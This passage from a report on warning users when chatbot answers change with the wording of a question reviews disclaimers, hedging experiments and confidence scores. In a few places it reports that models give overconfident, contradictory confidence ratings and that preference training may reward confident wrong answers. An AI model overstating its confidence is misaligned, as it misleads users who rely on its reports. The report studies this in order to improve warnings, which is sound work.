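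Showing the second answer is the only form of warning that gives this traveller the correct information on the screen. However, it doesn't show how often each answer came up, and if the rewordings produced four different answers, someone has to choose which to show. Adding the count would solve the first problem but make the message longer.

The button takes the fewest resources after the footer, but it is an unreliable check. If a new rewording has a 30% chance of getting the other answer, as the test suggests, one press would repeat the mistake 70% of the time, and three presses would all repeat it about a third of the time. The button is more useful to someone who asked, "It's fine to pack my power bank in my checked suitcase, isn't it?", because neutral wording would remove the hint. The traveller's actual question contained no hint, so the button would only give them another try.

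### Why seven in ten is not 70%

An agreement count shows how consistently one model answered a set of reworded questions, but the model can make the same mistake on all of them.

The chance that an answer is right also depends on how hard the questions are for the model. Suppose a count of exactly seven occurs for 4% of a model's right answers and 8% of its wrong ones. If the model gets 900 of 1,000 easy questions right, 36 right answers and 8 wrong ones will have a count of seven, so 82% of the answers with that count are right. If it gets only 400 of 1,000 hard questions right, the same message will appear with 16 right answers and 48 wrong ones, so only 25% are right.

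Ten rewordings are a small sample, so another ten might well have given five or nine matching answers. The prompt's formatting can also distort the count. In *What's the Difference?*, Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model 500 questions asking whether it agreed with an opinion. The answers split about evenly between agreeing and disagreeing when a line break separated the parts of the prompt, or when extra spaces were added, but 92% disagreed when two vertical bars separated the parts. A system that put all ten paraphrases into a template with those bars could get a high number of matching answers because of the template.

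To turn counts into probabilities, a developer would have to collect questions with known answers, record how often answers with each count were right, and repeat this for each model and kind of question. The system could then show the measured accuracy instead of the count.

Agreement between answers is still some evidence that they are correct. Anthropic's *Minimizing hallucinations*, an older guide for developers, says that if two outputs give the same house price, the price is less likely to be made up, and it advises readers to test the technique on their own examples. Castellano's *What is Model Council?*, a help page for the AI search company Perplexity, goes further, advising users of a feature that compares three models to "Move forward with confidence" where the models converge. People are likely to draw the same conclusion from "10 of 10 rewordings gave this answer", so an agreement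 count needs a second line, such as "The model may repeat the same mistake in every wording."

### What chat products show now

Most current notices are about mistakes in general. In 2025 ChatGPT's short notice was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", according to Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong*. OpenAI's longer help page, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, warns that "Confidence isn't reliability" and lists overconfident answers to ambiguous or complex questions among the errors to expect. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* advises users not to treat Claude as a singular source of truth and to look at the sources it cites. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* advises against relying on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice.

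Microsoft's terms of use from October 2025 described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only". TechBriefly's *Microsoft faces backlash over Copilot warning in its own terms* (2026) reports that, after criticism, the company called this legacy language that no longer reflected how people use Copilot and promised to change it. A notice that covers every possible error may limit a company's liability, but it gives users no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

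Some products let users check a particular answer. Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, a help page from 2024, describes a button that compared statements in a reply with Google search results and coloured them. Green meant that the search had found similar content. Orange meant that it had found either different content or nothing relevant. No colour meant that there wasn't enough information or that the statement wasn't a factual claim. A user who took orange to mean "wrong" would have misread some of the highlights. A wording warning would have the same problem if it used one colour for both "the answers conflict" and "we couldn't compare them". The current help page, Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, describes only links to sources.

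Other features compare answers from different models. In Microsoft's Model Council, part of an early-access programme, Copilot's research tool sends the same question to a GPT model and a Claude model. It keeps both reports in full and adds a summary of where they agree and differ. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) dates the feature to March 2026. Perplexity's version merges three models' answers into one that shows where they differ. Individuals can use it only on a $200-a-month plan.

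Both features send the same wording to two models. If a leading question pushed both models in the same direction, their answers would agree and the user would see no sign that the wording had affected them. A developer could fairly easily adapt the design to warn about wording by sending two wordings to one model and keeping the summary of differences.

None of these help pages tells users that a paraphrase may get a different answer. The nearest advice for users is in OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly*, which explains that hallucinations (plausible but unfounded answers) are more likely when a question is ambiguous. That helps with unclear questions, but the traveller's question was clear. For developers, Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends running the same prompt several times and looking for inconsistencies. This can reveal sampling randomness, but it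 would miss an answer that changes only when the prompt is reworded.

### A redesign at the Department for Education

Companies rarely explain how they arrived at a notice, but the UK's Department for Education did in a July 2026 post, *How we made AI responses easier to use and trust*. Its Find User Insights service answers questions about user research with an AI summary, and shows a disclaimer above the summary and the source documents below it.

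The team began by researching how people used the page and found that the existing disclaimer was a large part of the confusion. One user asked, "Can I use the research or not?" Another was surprised that the page didn't declare its use of AI. A subject expert complained that the summaries looked complete when much was missing.

The designers then wrote three versions of the banner and compared them in a design critique, a meeting where people review work in progress. The group slightly preferred the version that mentioned AI in its title. The revised banner states that AI wrote the summary from research and that the summary is a starting point. It adds that the source documents contain important context and limitations, and that users should check the original research before making a decision.

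The team's order of work is a good model for designing a wording warning, especially the step of finding out what users ask when they see the current message. Users who see "This answer changed when we reworded your question" would probably ask the same thing as users who saw the old banner, "Can I use it or not?" The evidence for the new banner is weaker. The team reports that the changes helped users understand the summaries, but gives no figures for understanding or for how often people opened the sources. The slight preference in the critique isn't enough to show which version works best.

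The team also changed the rest of the page, because users experienced it as a whole. Users found the summaries long and got tired of scrolling past the document details below each one, so the designers shortened the details and instructed the model to write more plainly. In a ChatGPT trial, the instructions cut one summary's score on the Hemingway readability scale, where lower is easier, from 14 to 8. In the live service, the score fell only to 11. The team says this was because the live model also had to find research and link its summary to the documents, which weakened the effect of the style instructions. An instruction to mention wording sensitivity could weaken in the same way, which is another reason for the interface to add the warning.

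The Department for Education's *When 'guidance' is not guidance* describes moving material about what could go wrong from an upfront guidance page into support that appears at the moment of use. The department's *How we designed and refined our AI search experience* describes suggested questions that users can select and edit. These help people phrase a question, but they don't show whether another phrasing would have changed the answer.

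### Tools that show prompt writers the effect of wording

Tools already exist to help people find the best wording for a prompt they will use repeatedly, such as an instruction for sorting thousands of news articles. *PromptAid* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface that suggests replacement words and paraphrases for an instruction and plots each version by its accuracy on 20 test items with known labels. The interface discards paraphrases that are too close to the original. It also estimates whether changing a word or rephrasing the whole instruction is more likely to help next.

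In the PromptAid demonstration, the model sorted 60% of the test articles correctly when given the instruction "What label best describes this news article?" Replacing "label" with "topic" raised this to 70%, and a further paraphrase raised it to 80%. The test used 20 articles, so the total improvement was four more correct answers, and when many wordings are tried on so few articles, the best score is partly luck. Ten computer science students with little experience of language models tried both PromptAid and a plain text box. They found PromptAid less mentally demanding and were more confident in the prompts they produced with it. The models were small and are now very old, but the interface doesn't depend on them.

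An ordinary user could not use PromptAid as it stands. It ranks wordings by accuracy, but the traveller has one question and doesn't know the correct answer. A plot of wordings would therefore show only which ones agree, and the traveller might pick the wording whose answer they prefer. A version for ordinary users would have to drop the ranking, generate and check the paraphrases automatically, and replace its six linked panels with a sentence or two and a link to an outside source.

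Spotlight, a tool by Hedderich and colleagues, compares longer texts. It generates many outputs for each of two prompts and finds words or groups of words that appear systematically more often in one set. Using many outputs separates the effect of the prompt from sampling randomness, which a reader can't do with one answer to each prompt. When the researchers asked a model for stories about a doctor, 73% of the doctors were women. When they named the doctor Smith, 99% were men, and Spotlight identified "he" as a difference. Adding a name changes the prompt's meaning, but the method works equally well for prompts that mean the same thing.

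The Spotlight user study gives reason to doubt warnings that rely on people to compare answers themselves. Fifty crowdworkers read two groups of ten short texts and described any differences. Without Spotlight's word patterns, fewer than 60% noticed that the doctors' gender differed between the groups, and only 25% noticed that farms in the two groups of stories grew different crops. In the farm stories, 54% reported differences that weren't systematic. Showing the patterns helped, especially with the crops. Readers can easily see that "yes" and "no" conflict, but if a warning shows two long answers about a tenancy or a medicine, it needs a line that points out the difference.

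To be useful to ordinary users, Spotlight would need to turn its word patterns into plain sentences and work with far fewer outputs. In one test, the pattern-finding method the researchers chose missed a clear gender difference with 10 texts per prompt and found it with 50. At that rate, comparing two wordings of a question would take 100 answers.

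## Disclaimers and hedges in words

Most warnings about AI answers are plain sentences. A generic disclaimer is the same on every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt. A hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", appears on only some answers, so it might help. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 40% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with less than 5% of the rest.

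A fixed notice can still correct the belief that chatbots are nearly always right, and it can prompt people to read an answer critically before they accept it. But users have to find the wrong answers themselves.

### A fuller warning about AI in general

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* compared the usual short notice with a much more thorough set of warning cards. All 500 US participants read the same five health conversations with a chatbot. A comparison group of 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first worked through the cards, each of which named a risk, gave an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. They had to wait five seconds on each card, rate the risk's importance and say whether they had already known about it. Few real users would sit through this much instruction, so the experiment tested general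 warnings under favorable conditions.

The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about AI risks in general, and adding an explanation of how language models work made no clear difference. But the cards didn't make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot. That rating was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference small enough to be chance, and the researchers had predicted an increase.

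Every group saw some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show whether the short notice has any effect. Participants never had to accept or reject an answer, so the researchers didn't measure reliance, and the fall in trust may not have improved anyone's decisions. Lower confidence might even be an improvement in people who had been overconfident.

Participants' written comments suggest one reason the cards didn't help them decide. Many wrote that people should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. Others dismissed the examples because their own chatbot had never behaved so badly, and one attributed the difference to paying $20 a month. A wording warning has an advantage here because it describes what just happened with the user's own question.

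Prior knowledge also seemed to matter. Among participants who saw only the short notice, those who did worst on a two-question test about language models trusted the models most and were most confident about when to rely on them. The cards brought this group closer to the well-informed participants, but only the well-informed became more confident in their decisions about reliance. This exploratory analysis tested many combinations, so some of the pattern may be chance. If the pattern holds, a warning about wording may puzzle the people who most need it, because someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database has no reason to expect that rephrasing a question could change the answer.

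### A reminder after every piece of advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured reliance in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They gave 400 people two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars of beans to count. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common and paid a small bonus for correct answers.

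One group saw the advice as the model wrote it. A second group saw the same advice followed by a fixed reminder to verify the information, because the model might not know the full context. A third group saw the advice with the words the model had been less sure of in colour. The fourth group saw the model's reasoning without its final answer and had to work out the answer themselves. The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their own first answer.

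| Advice on the logic questions | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a fixed disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words coloured | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The ratio divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, so 1 means that people couldn't tell them apart. Only the disclaimer raised it significantly, which is surprising because the same disclaimer appeared on right and wrong advice. It probably made people reread the argument, and on a logic question a careful reader can find the flaw. An answer about whether power banks may go in checked luggage offers no comparable reasoning to check.

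The result is also fragile. Bo and colleagues compared this ratio for three kinds of altered advice with the ratio for unaltered advice, on the logic questions and on three measures of the bean estimates. Only one of these twelve comparisons had a p-value below the usual 5% threshold, at 4%. If the alterations had no effect, twelve independent tests would still produce at least one such result nearly half the time, although these tests overlap, so the true chance is lower. On the bean jars, no alteration improved the ratio significantly.

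On the logic questions, better reliance didn't significantly raise scores either. This is partly because the researchers counted it as good reliance when someone kept a wrong answer instead of switching to the model's different wrong answer. The rules also barred participants from consulting other sources, so they couldn't follow the disclaimer's instructions. A disclaimer might help more when people can look things up and do so.

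Withholding the final answer reduced overreliance, but it also made people less likely to use good advice. On the bean jars, the share of people who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, while the share who moved towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%. These changes nearly cancel out when half the advice is good, but they would do more harm than good with a chatbot that is usually right. Participants also spent much longer on the advice when the answer was withheld, whereas the disclaimer took hardly any extra time.

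Across all the logic questions, people gained more confidence after wrongly following or ignoring the advice than after a correct decision. The disclaimer group was a partial exception, because when its members followed the advice, they gained less confidence if it was wrong than if it was right.

### Whether people stop noticing

Bo and colleagues doubt that the disclaimer's effect would last. They point to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that keep proving unfounded, and suggest that disclaimers may work best on new or occasional users. Their experiment took most people about ten minutes, which was too short to test this. The participants who read the health-risk cards also saw them only once.

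*The Transparency Trap* (2026) comes closest to evidence of people overlooking AI disclaimers. Participants rated information about AI, finance and medicine, and disclaimers influenced them about equally in all three fields, with average ratings of 3.24, 3.27 and 3.23. They trusted the AI information least, but still rated it above the midpoint of the scale. The paper describes the results as consistent with banner blindness, the habit of skipping parts of a screen that look like advertisements or routine notices. Ratings like these can't show whether people read a notice and dismissed it or never read it. They also can't show that people paid more attention the first time they saw one.

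Some participants in the same study took the disclaimer in an unintended way. One felt that it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, and so trusted the information more. A disclaimer that seems candid can therefore work against its purpose for some readers.

Without direct evidence, a developer can only estimate how often people would see each kind of message and how often it would be justified. Someone who asks ten questions a day would see a fixed notice about 300 times a month. A warning on the 15% of answers that change with rewording would appear about 45 times, and 18 of those answers would be wrong, so users would have more reason to keep reading it. But with the more accurate model considered earlier, whose answers were wrong 2% of the time, only three or four of about 33 warnings a month would concern a wrong answer. If alarm fatigue works as Bo and colleagues suspect, users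 will stop reading even a selective warning as models improve, unless its developer also makes it more selective.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Later work on hedges usually starts from an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions, chosen so that most people wouldn't know the answer and couldn't find it with a quick search. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and a fourth had no AI. Everyone could use other sources.

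The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, with minor edits. Four were right and four were wrong. One group saw them without hedges. A second group saw half of them with first-person hedges, which replaced the plain "Yes" or "No" with openings such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". A third group saw half of them with impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

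| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

Compared with unhedged answers, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. People in the no-AI group reached the same answer as the AI 58.4% of the time without seeing it. They were the most accurate group because half of the AI's answers were wrong. With a modern chatbot, they would probably have done worse than the other groups.

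Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, none of them statistically significant. Still, the evidence that a warning has to say "I" is weak. When Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedge directly, neither agreement nor accuracy differed significantly. Within each group, the impersonal hedge made the bigger difference, cutting agreement from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones, while the first-person hedge cut it from 79.5% to 73.4%.

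The first-person hedges may have made people warier of every answer, including the unhedged ones. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the impersonal group and 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. These figures come from separate statistical models and have wide margins of error, so the comparison is rough. If the pattern is real, an occasional "I'm not sure" also works as a general disclaimer, perhaps a more effective one than a notice at the bottom of the screen.

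Of the 186 participants who saw hedges, 102 thought the AI hedged because it couldn't answer that particular question, for instance after finding conflicting information. A few thought it was trying to avoid liability or seem more human. Participants who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the system's own limits (20.7% against 7.4%), while those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. The explanations Kim and colleagues list don't include the possibility that a different wording would have produced a different answer. Users won't guess this from an ordinary hedge, so a wording warning has to state it.

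### What a misplaced hedge costs

The medical experiment placed hedges at random, so its results show how people react to the words alone. We can therefore estimate what would happen if a system added the same words to answers flagged by a wording test. The first two rows of the table show how often participants were correct without and with a hedge. The last two rows apply the changes in accuracy to the chatbot that gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

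| | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants correct when the AI was right | 92.2% → 89.2% | 94.8% → 83.1% |
| Participants correct when the AI was wrong | 43.6% → 52.0% | 32.8% → 48.0% |
| Change in correct decisions if all 1,000 answers have a hedge | −19 | −90 |
| Change if only the 150 flagged answers have one | +2 | −1 |

Hedging every answer does more harm than good, as the blanket warning did in the earlier example. Hedging only the flagged answers avoids nearly all of that harm but brings almost no benefit, since 90 of the 150 flagged answers are right. The margins of error are far too wide to rank the two phrasings on these figures. The estimate also assumes that people would react to well-placed hedges exactly as they did to random ones. They might instead learn that the hedges meant something and respond more strongly, or they might look the answer up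 instead of guessing.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows what better-placed hedges could achieve. Participants judged turns by an AI system. In one condition, the researchers put hedges on 36 turns they knew to be wrong and on no correct ones. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct turns didn't change significantly. No real system can place hedges this well, because doing so requires having the right answers in advance.

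In another condition, the system used a measure of its own uncertainty to decide which turns to hedge. Of the turns it hedged, 69% were wrong, much better than the wording alarm's 40%. Hedging reduced acceptance of wrong turns from 57% to 41%, though that difference could be due to chance, and reduced acceptance of correct turns from 87% to 49%. Per 100 hedged turns, people would accept about 11 fewer wrong answers and about 11 fewer right ones, so the hedges would gain nothing. If people reacted the same way to hedges placed by the wording alarm, they would accept about 6 fewer wrong answers and 22 fewer right ones per 100 hedged turns.

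The loss from a false alarm, a hedge on a right answer, was three percentage points with the first-person phrasing in the medical experiment and more than 37 in this one. The tasks were very different, and nobody has measured the loss for a wording warning. It may be the most important unknown, since most of the answers such a warning flags are likely to be right.

Leaving a hedge out can also mislead. Acceptance of the errors that the system failed to hedge rose from 56% to 62%. This small change may be noise, but it makes sense that people who have seen some hedged answers would find the unhedged ones more convincing. With a wording warning, people would be most likely to place this undeserved confidence in answers that a model gets wrong in the same way under every wording.

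### What the model knows and what the user hears

Hedges might still be worth having, because people are bad at spotting errors in fluent text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how bad they are at it. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The study compared these estimates with the probability that the model had assigned to the answer, which users don't normally see.

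For the three models tested, the internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations managed only about 0.59 to 0.60, and on multiple-choice questions they also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The internal figures are close to the averages that Wang and Zhang report for paraphrase tests, so a wording test may well provide information about an answer's reliability that its reader can't see.

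Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", at three lengths. Participants' estimates rose with the certainty of the phrase. But longer explanations also raised confidence without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. A short hedge at the start of a long, fluent answer may therefore lose some of its effect by the end, which is a reason to keep flagged answers short or to repeat the warning next to the claim it applies to.

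People's estimates were closer to the model's when the phrases matched its actual confidence. The researchers simulated this by reanalyzing only the cases where the phrase happened to match. They did not test how people react to a system whose hedges always match its confidence.

In the matched cases, people knew better when to doubt the model, but even then their own answers were no more accurate. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. A warning can lead people to the right answer only if they have another way of finding it. This is a serious problem for warnings about question wording, because people usually ask a chatbot things they don't know.

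The way models hedge gives further reasons for the program that runs the test, and not the model, to add the warning. According to a literature review in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), models tend to give decisive answers, hedge little, and use hedging words inconsistently. One experiment in that review found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the user's words sounded anxious, so the hedge can itself depend on how someone asks. Duan, Liu and colleagues found in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* that phrases such as "likely" carry some information about a model's confidence, but that models use them differently from people. A reader who takes a model's "very likely" in its ordinary sense may be misled.

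### An experiment in which hedging didn't help

*Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen and Do, 2026) found that hedges didn't improve accuracy among undergraduates in Vietnam. The students read a passage about Hollywood and answered one question with four options. The AI's answer was always wrong and came with a persuasive explanation. For one group it was worded confidently, and for another it included hedges such as "perhaps" and "not fully certain". Of the students who saw the confident version, 44.9% chose the correct option, compared with 30% of those who saw the hesitant version.

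The drop could easily be chance, because the groups had only 49 and 30 students. The share who chose the AI's wrong option was 34.7% in the first group and 40% in the second. Hedging might have reduced that share by as much as 17 percentage points or raised it by as much as 27. These results are compatible with an effect as large as the one in the medical study and also with a harmful one, and a single question about a single passage isn't enough to tell which.

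The questions also differed in whether rejecting a wrong answer was enough to be right. It was in the medical experiment, where anyone who rejected a wrong "yes" was correct, but a student in Hanoi who rejected the wrong option still had three others to choose from. Real questions are usually more like the ones in Hanoi, since rejecting a chatbot's date for a treaty doesn't tell the user the correct date.

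Nguyen and Do suggest that hesitant language may have seemed humble and so made the AI more persuasive. They didn't measure this, but it is consistent with *The Transparency Trap*, in which some participants read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. Similarly, a wording warning that describes careful checking could reassure people even when the check found a problem. For example, "We tested this answer with ten rewordings" sounds like a sign of quality until the reader gets to the result.

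In two other groups, the students had to answer before they saw the AI's advice. This should have made them harder to sway, but after they saw the advice, the share with the correct answer fell from 35.7% to 21.4% in one group and from 46.7% to 20% in the other. Their confidence in their answers didn't change significantly. Some of them apparently gave in to the AI without being persuaded, and a disclaimer or hedge that only lowers people's opinion of an answer may not prevent that.

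### Users who prefer the confident version

People may prefer answers without a warning, even when the warning would improve their decisions. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed people pairs of ChatGPT replies about recent events that the model couldn't have known about. One reply included a disclaimer that the model might not know the answer, and the other gave false information. Participants were told that one of the two replies was false, but they still preferred the false one in 69.6% of choices. In a second version of the experiment, participants had to judge whether a sentence in their chosen reply was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. They still chose the false reply 68.25% of the time.

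This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody needed the information and participants may have picked the more interesting reply. The statistical tests also treated each person's five choices as independent, which makes the results seem more certain than they are. In the second version, the preference came almost entirely from people with bachelor's degrees, who chose the false reply 76% of the time. People with graduate degrees chose it 16% of the time, but there were only about nine of them. Participants also rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and some commented that they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted ignorance.

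A wording warning doesn't withhold an answer, so another pair of experiments by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues is more relevant. They compared an ordinary reply with one that put true statements in underlined bold and crossed out false ones in grey. People preferred the unmarked reply in 60.1% of choices, and some said it looked neater. When they had to judge a sentence afterwards, the preference almost disappeared (51%). People seem more willing to accept a warning when they expect to use the information and a mistake will have consequences for them.

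The markings helped less than they should have. Participants who chose the marked reply could still see it when they judged the sentence, and its formatting showed the correct answer. Yet only 74% of them answered correctly, compared with 70% of those who chose the unmarked reply. Many who chose the marked reply evidently missed the markings or didn't use them, even though they had just read what the markings meant.

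Hedges also affect whether people want to use a system again. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges raised accuracy most but made people least willing to use the AI. Their wish to use it averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. Bo and colleagues found that people rated the model's advice as less helpful with any of the three alterations tested, including the disclaimer.

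This gives developers a reason to avoid hedges, and training may also discourage them. Developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of replies. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this rewards confident answers, whether or not they are right, as do Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, although neither team tested it. A company that chose its warning about question wording by asking users which version they liked would probably pick the mildest one or leave the warning out.

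### "This answer depends on how you asked"

None of these experiments tested a warning about wording, but they suggest that the most obvious one, "This answer depends on how you asked," should appear only when a test has found that different wordings produce different answers. A fixed notice about mistakes can also stay on the screen, because some answers are wrong under every wording. There is little evidence that such a notice helps, but it has almost no downside.

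The phrase "how you asked" could also make some readers think they asked badly. Some participants who read the health-risk cards blamed users for the chatbot's failures, and one attributed its inappropriate assumptions to "not telling the AI ahead of time". Readers who think this way might rephrase the question until they got an answer they liked. "I got a different answer when I reworded your question" attributes the same result to the system. Its use of the first person may also help, although the medical experiment leaves that in doubt.

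Both sentences tell the user to be careful without suggesting what to do. The health-risk cards had the same problem, and in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, knowing when to doubt an answer didn't help people who had no better source. The traveller with the power bank needs a message more like "I got different answers when I reworded your question. Check your airline's battery rules before you pack." The message should come before the answer, because a traveller who reads a confident "Yes" first may not read any further. The hedges that worked in the medical experiment also came first, replacing the opening "Yes" or "No".

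A fair test of this message would need at least four groups: one with no warning, one with a fixed disclaimer, one with the wording warning on randomly chosen answers, and one with the wording warning on answers that had changed when the question was reworded. Comparing the last two would show how much of any benefit came from choosing those answers and how much came from the warning text alone. Participants should be free to look things up, and the AI should be right about as often as current chatbots are. In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong about half the time, which makes almost any warning look better than it would in ordinary use.

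## Confidence scores, labels and highlighted words

A score such as "70% confident" looks more exact than a hedge, and a highlighted word shows the user where to look. But confidence can be calculated in several ways, and a user who sees only the result can't know which method the developers used.

### How a system gets its score

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts the methods into three groups: those that use word probabilities, those that ask the model how sure it is, and those that compare several answers.

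A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and then choosing one. If its answer to the traveller with the power bank begins with "Yes", the probability of that word is a fair measure of how strongly the model favoured "Yes" over "No". In longer answers, the probabilities depend on phrasing as well as facts. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a user who pointed out that a low probability may only reflect a choice between "footballer" and "football player". A reply of 50 words, each with a probability of 95%, has an overall probability of about 8%, so developers usually take an average instead. Villavicencio and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the probabilities within each word. A word made of three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 would score about 0.74, shown on screen as 26% uncertainty.

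Asking the model for a score is simpler, but the score may have little to do with the model's word probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, had 30 open models rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On individual questions, the ratings had an average correlation of only 0.135 with the probabilities, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The probabilities aren't the truth either, but in models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, the ratings also matched accuracy poorly. On average, these models' stated confidence was about 29 percentage points away from the share of answers they got right. Remarks such as praise or criticism before the question could raise the ratings without bringing them closer to the probabilities, so a self-reported score can also depend on wording.

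Models also give high confidence scores to answers that contradict each other. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a test in which models rated each of four options, only one of which could be right, so the scores should have added up to 100%. When the answer was presented as the model's own, the totals averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method. When it was presented as the user's, the totals were lower but still well over 100%. A chatbot that answers "Yes" to one wording and "No" to another could therefore report 90% confidence both times.

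An agreement score is the share of answers that match. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), for example, puts each question into five differently worded templates. One of its confidence measures is the share of the five answers that match the chosen answer, so the score can only be a multiple of 20%.

The traveller might see "70% confident" in any of these cases:

| Source of the 70% | What happened | What the traveller can't see |
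|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | The model gave "Yes" a 70% chance of being the next word | Another wording might have given "Yes" a much lower chance |
| The model's own estimate | The model wrote "70%" when the system asked how sure it was | It might have written "70%" for "No" as well |
| Agreement | Seven of ten rewordings got "Yes" | The model may repeat the same mistake in different words |

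### Why an ordinary score can't replace a wording test

Even a well-calibrated confidence score may not be low for answers that change with the question's wording, so developers may still need a separate wording test. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models. Most gave steady scores when the prompt's format changed and the answer kept its meaning. But the scores also changed little when the answer's meaning changed, which is when they should change.

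The usual tests can miss this weakness. Xia and colleagues simulated a score based only on how hard the question is, regardless of the answer. Its calibration was almost perfect, and its AUROC was 0.83, better than the averages for most of the wording tests described earlier. Yet the score would be the same for "Yes" and "No". The traveller could learn from it that chatbots often get this kind of question wrong, but not that this chatbot had given both answers.

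Rewording the question can also change the confidence score. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) pools scores from several paraphrases to try to make the score more stable. Averaging the scores can hide an exception. If "Yes" gets a probability of 0.9 under nine wordings and 0.2 under the tenth, the average is 0.83. Taking the lowest score instead gives 0.2, but a single bad paraphrase could then determine the result.

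Xin and colleagues use the pooled scores to produce a set of possible answers instead of a percentage. They score the options on questions with known answers and find a cut-off that the correct option passes at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For a new question, the system keeps every option that passes. If the set contained both "Yes" and "No", the traveller would see that the system can't decide between them. The 90% is an average over many questions, not the chance that this particular set contains the correct answer. The method also needs a fixed list of options and, in its main version, access to the model's internal states, so it suits a multiple-choice test better than an open conversation.

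### What people think "confidence" means

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) examines how ordinary users understand these displays. Four of its six authors did the work at Meta, which has its own chatbot. The researchers first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant.

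Some interviewees took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings without noticing. Researchers define confidence more narrowly. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), for instance, defines it as a score for one particular answer, and uncertainty as the spread of the model's beliefs over all possible answers.

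People act differently depending on how they interpret a confidence score. Someone who reads "85% confident" as a probability might still look up an important answer, because about one in seven such answers would be wrong. Someone who reads it as "85% of this comes from the source" might look for the part that doesn't. Someone who reads it as proof that the answer has been checked has no reason to check it again.

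Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact, although some found them vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated them. Interviewees also used confidence to plan their own effort, and one said it would show "how much research I should put in myself". A warning about wording should also help users plan their effort, but it has to make clear that they still need to do the research.

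### High and low confidence on the same answers

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the answers contained an important error, such as advice to water a snake plant every day.

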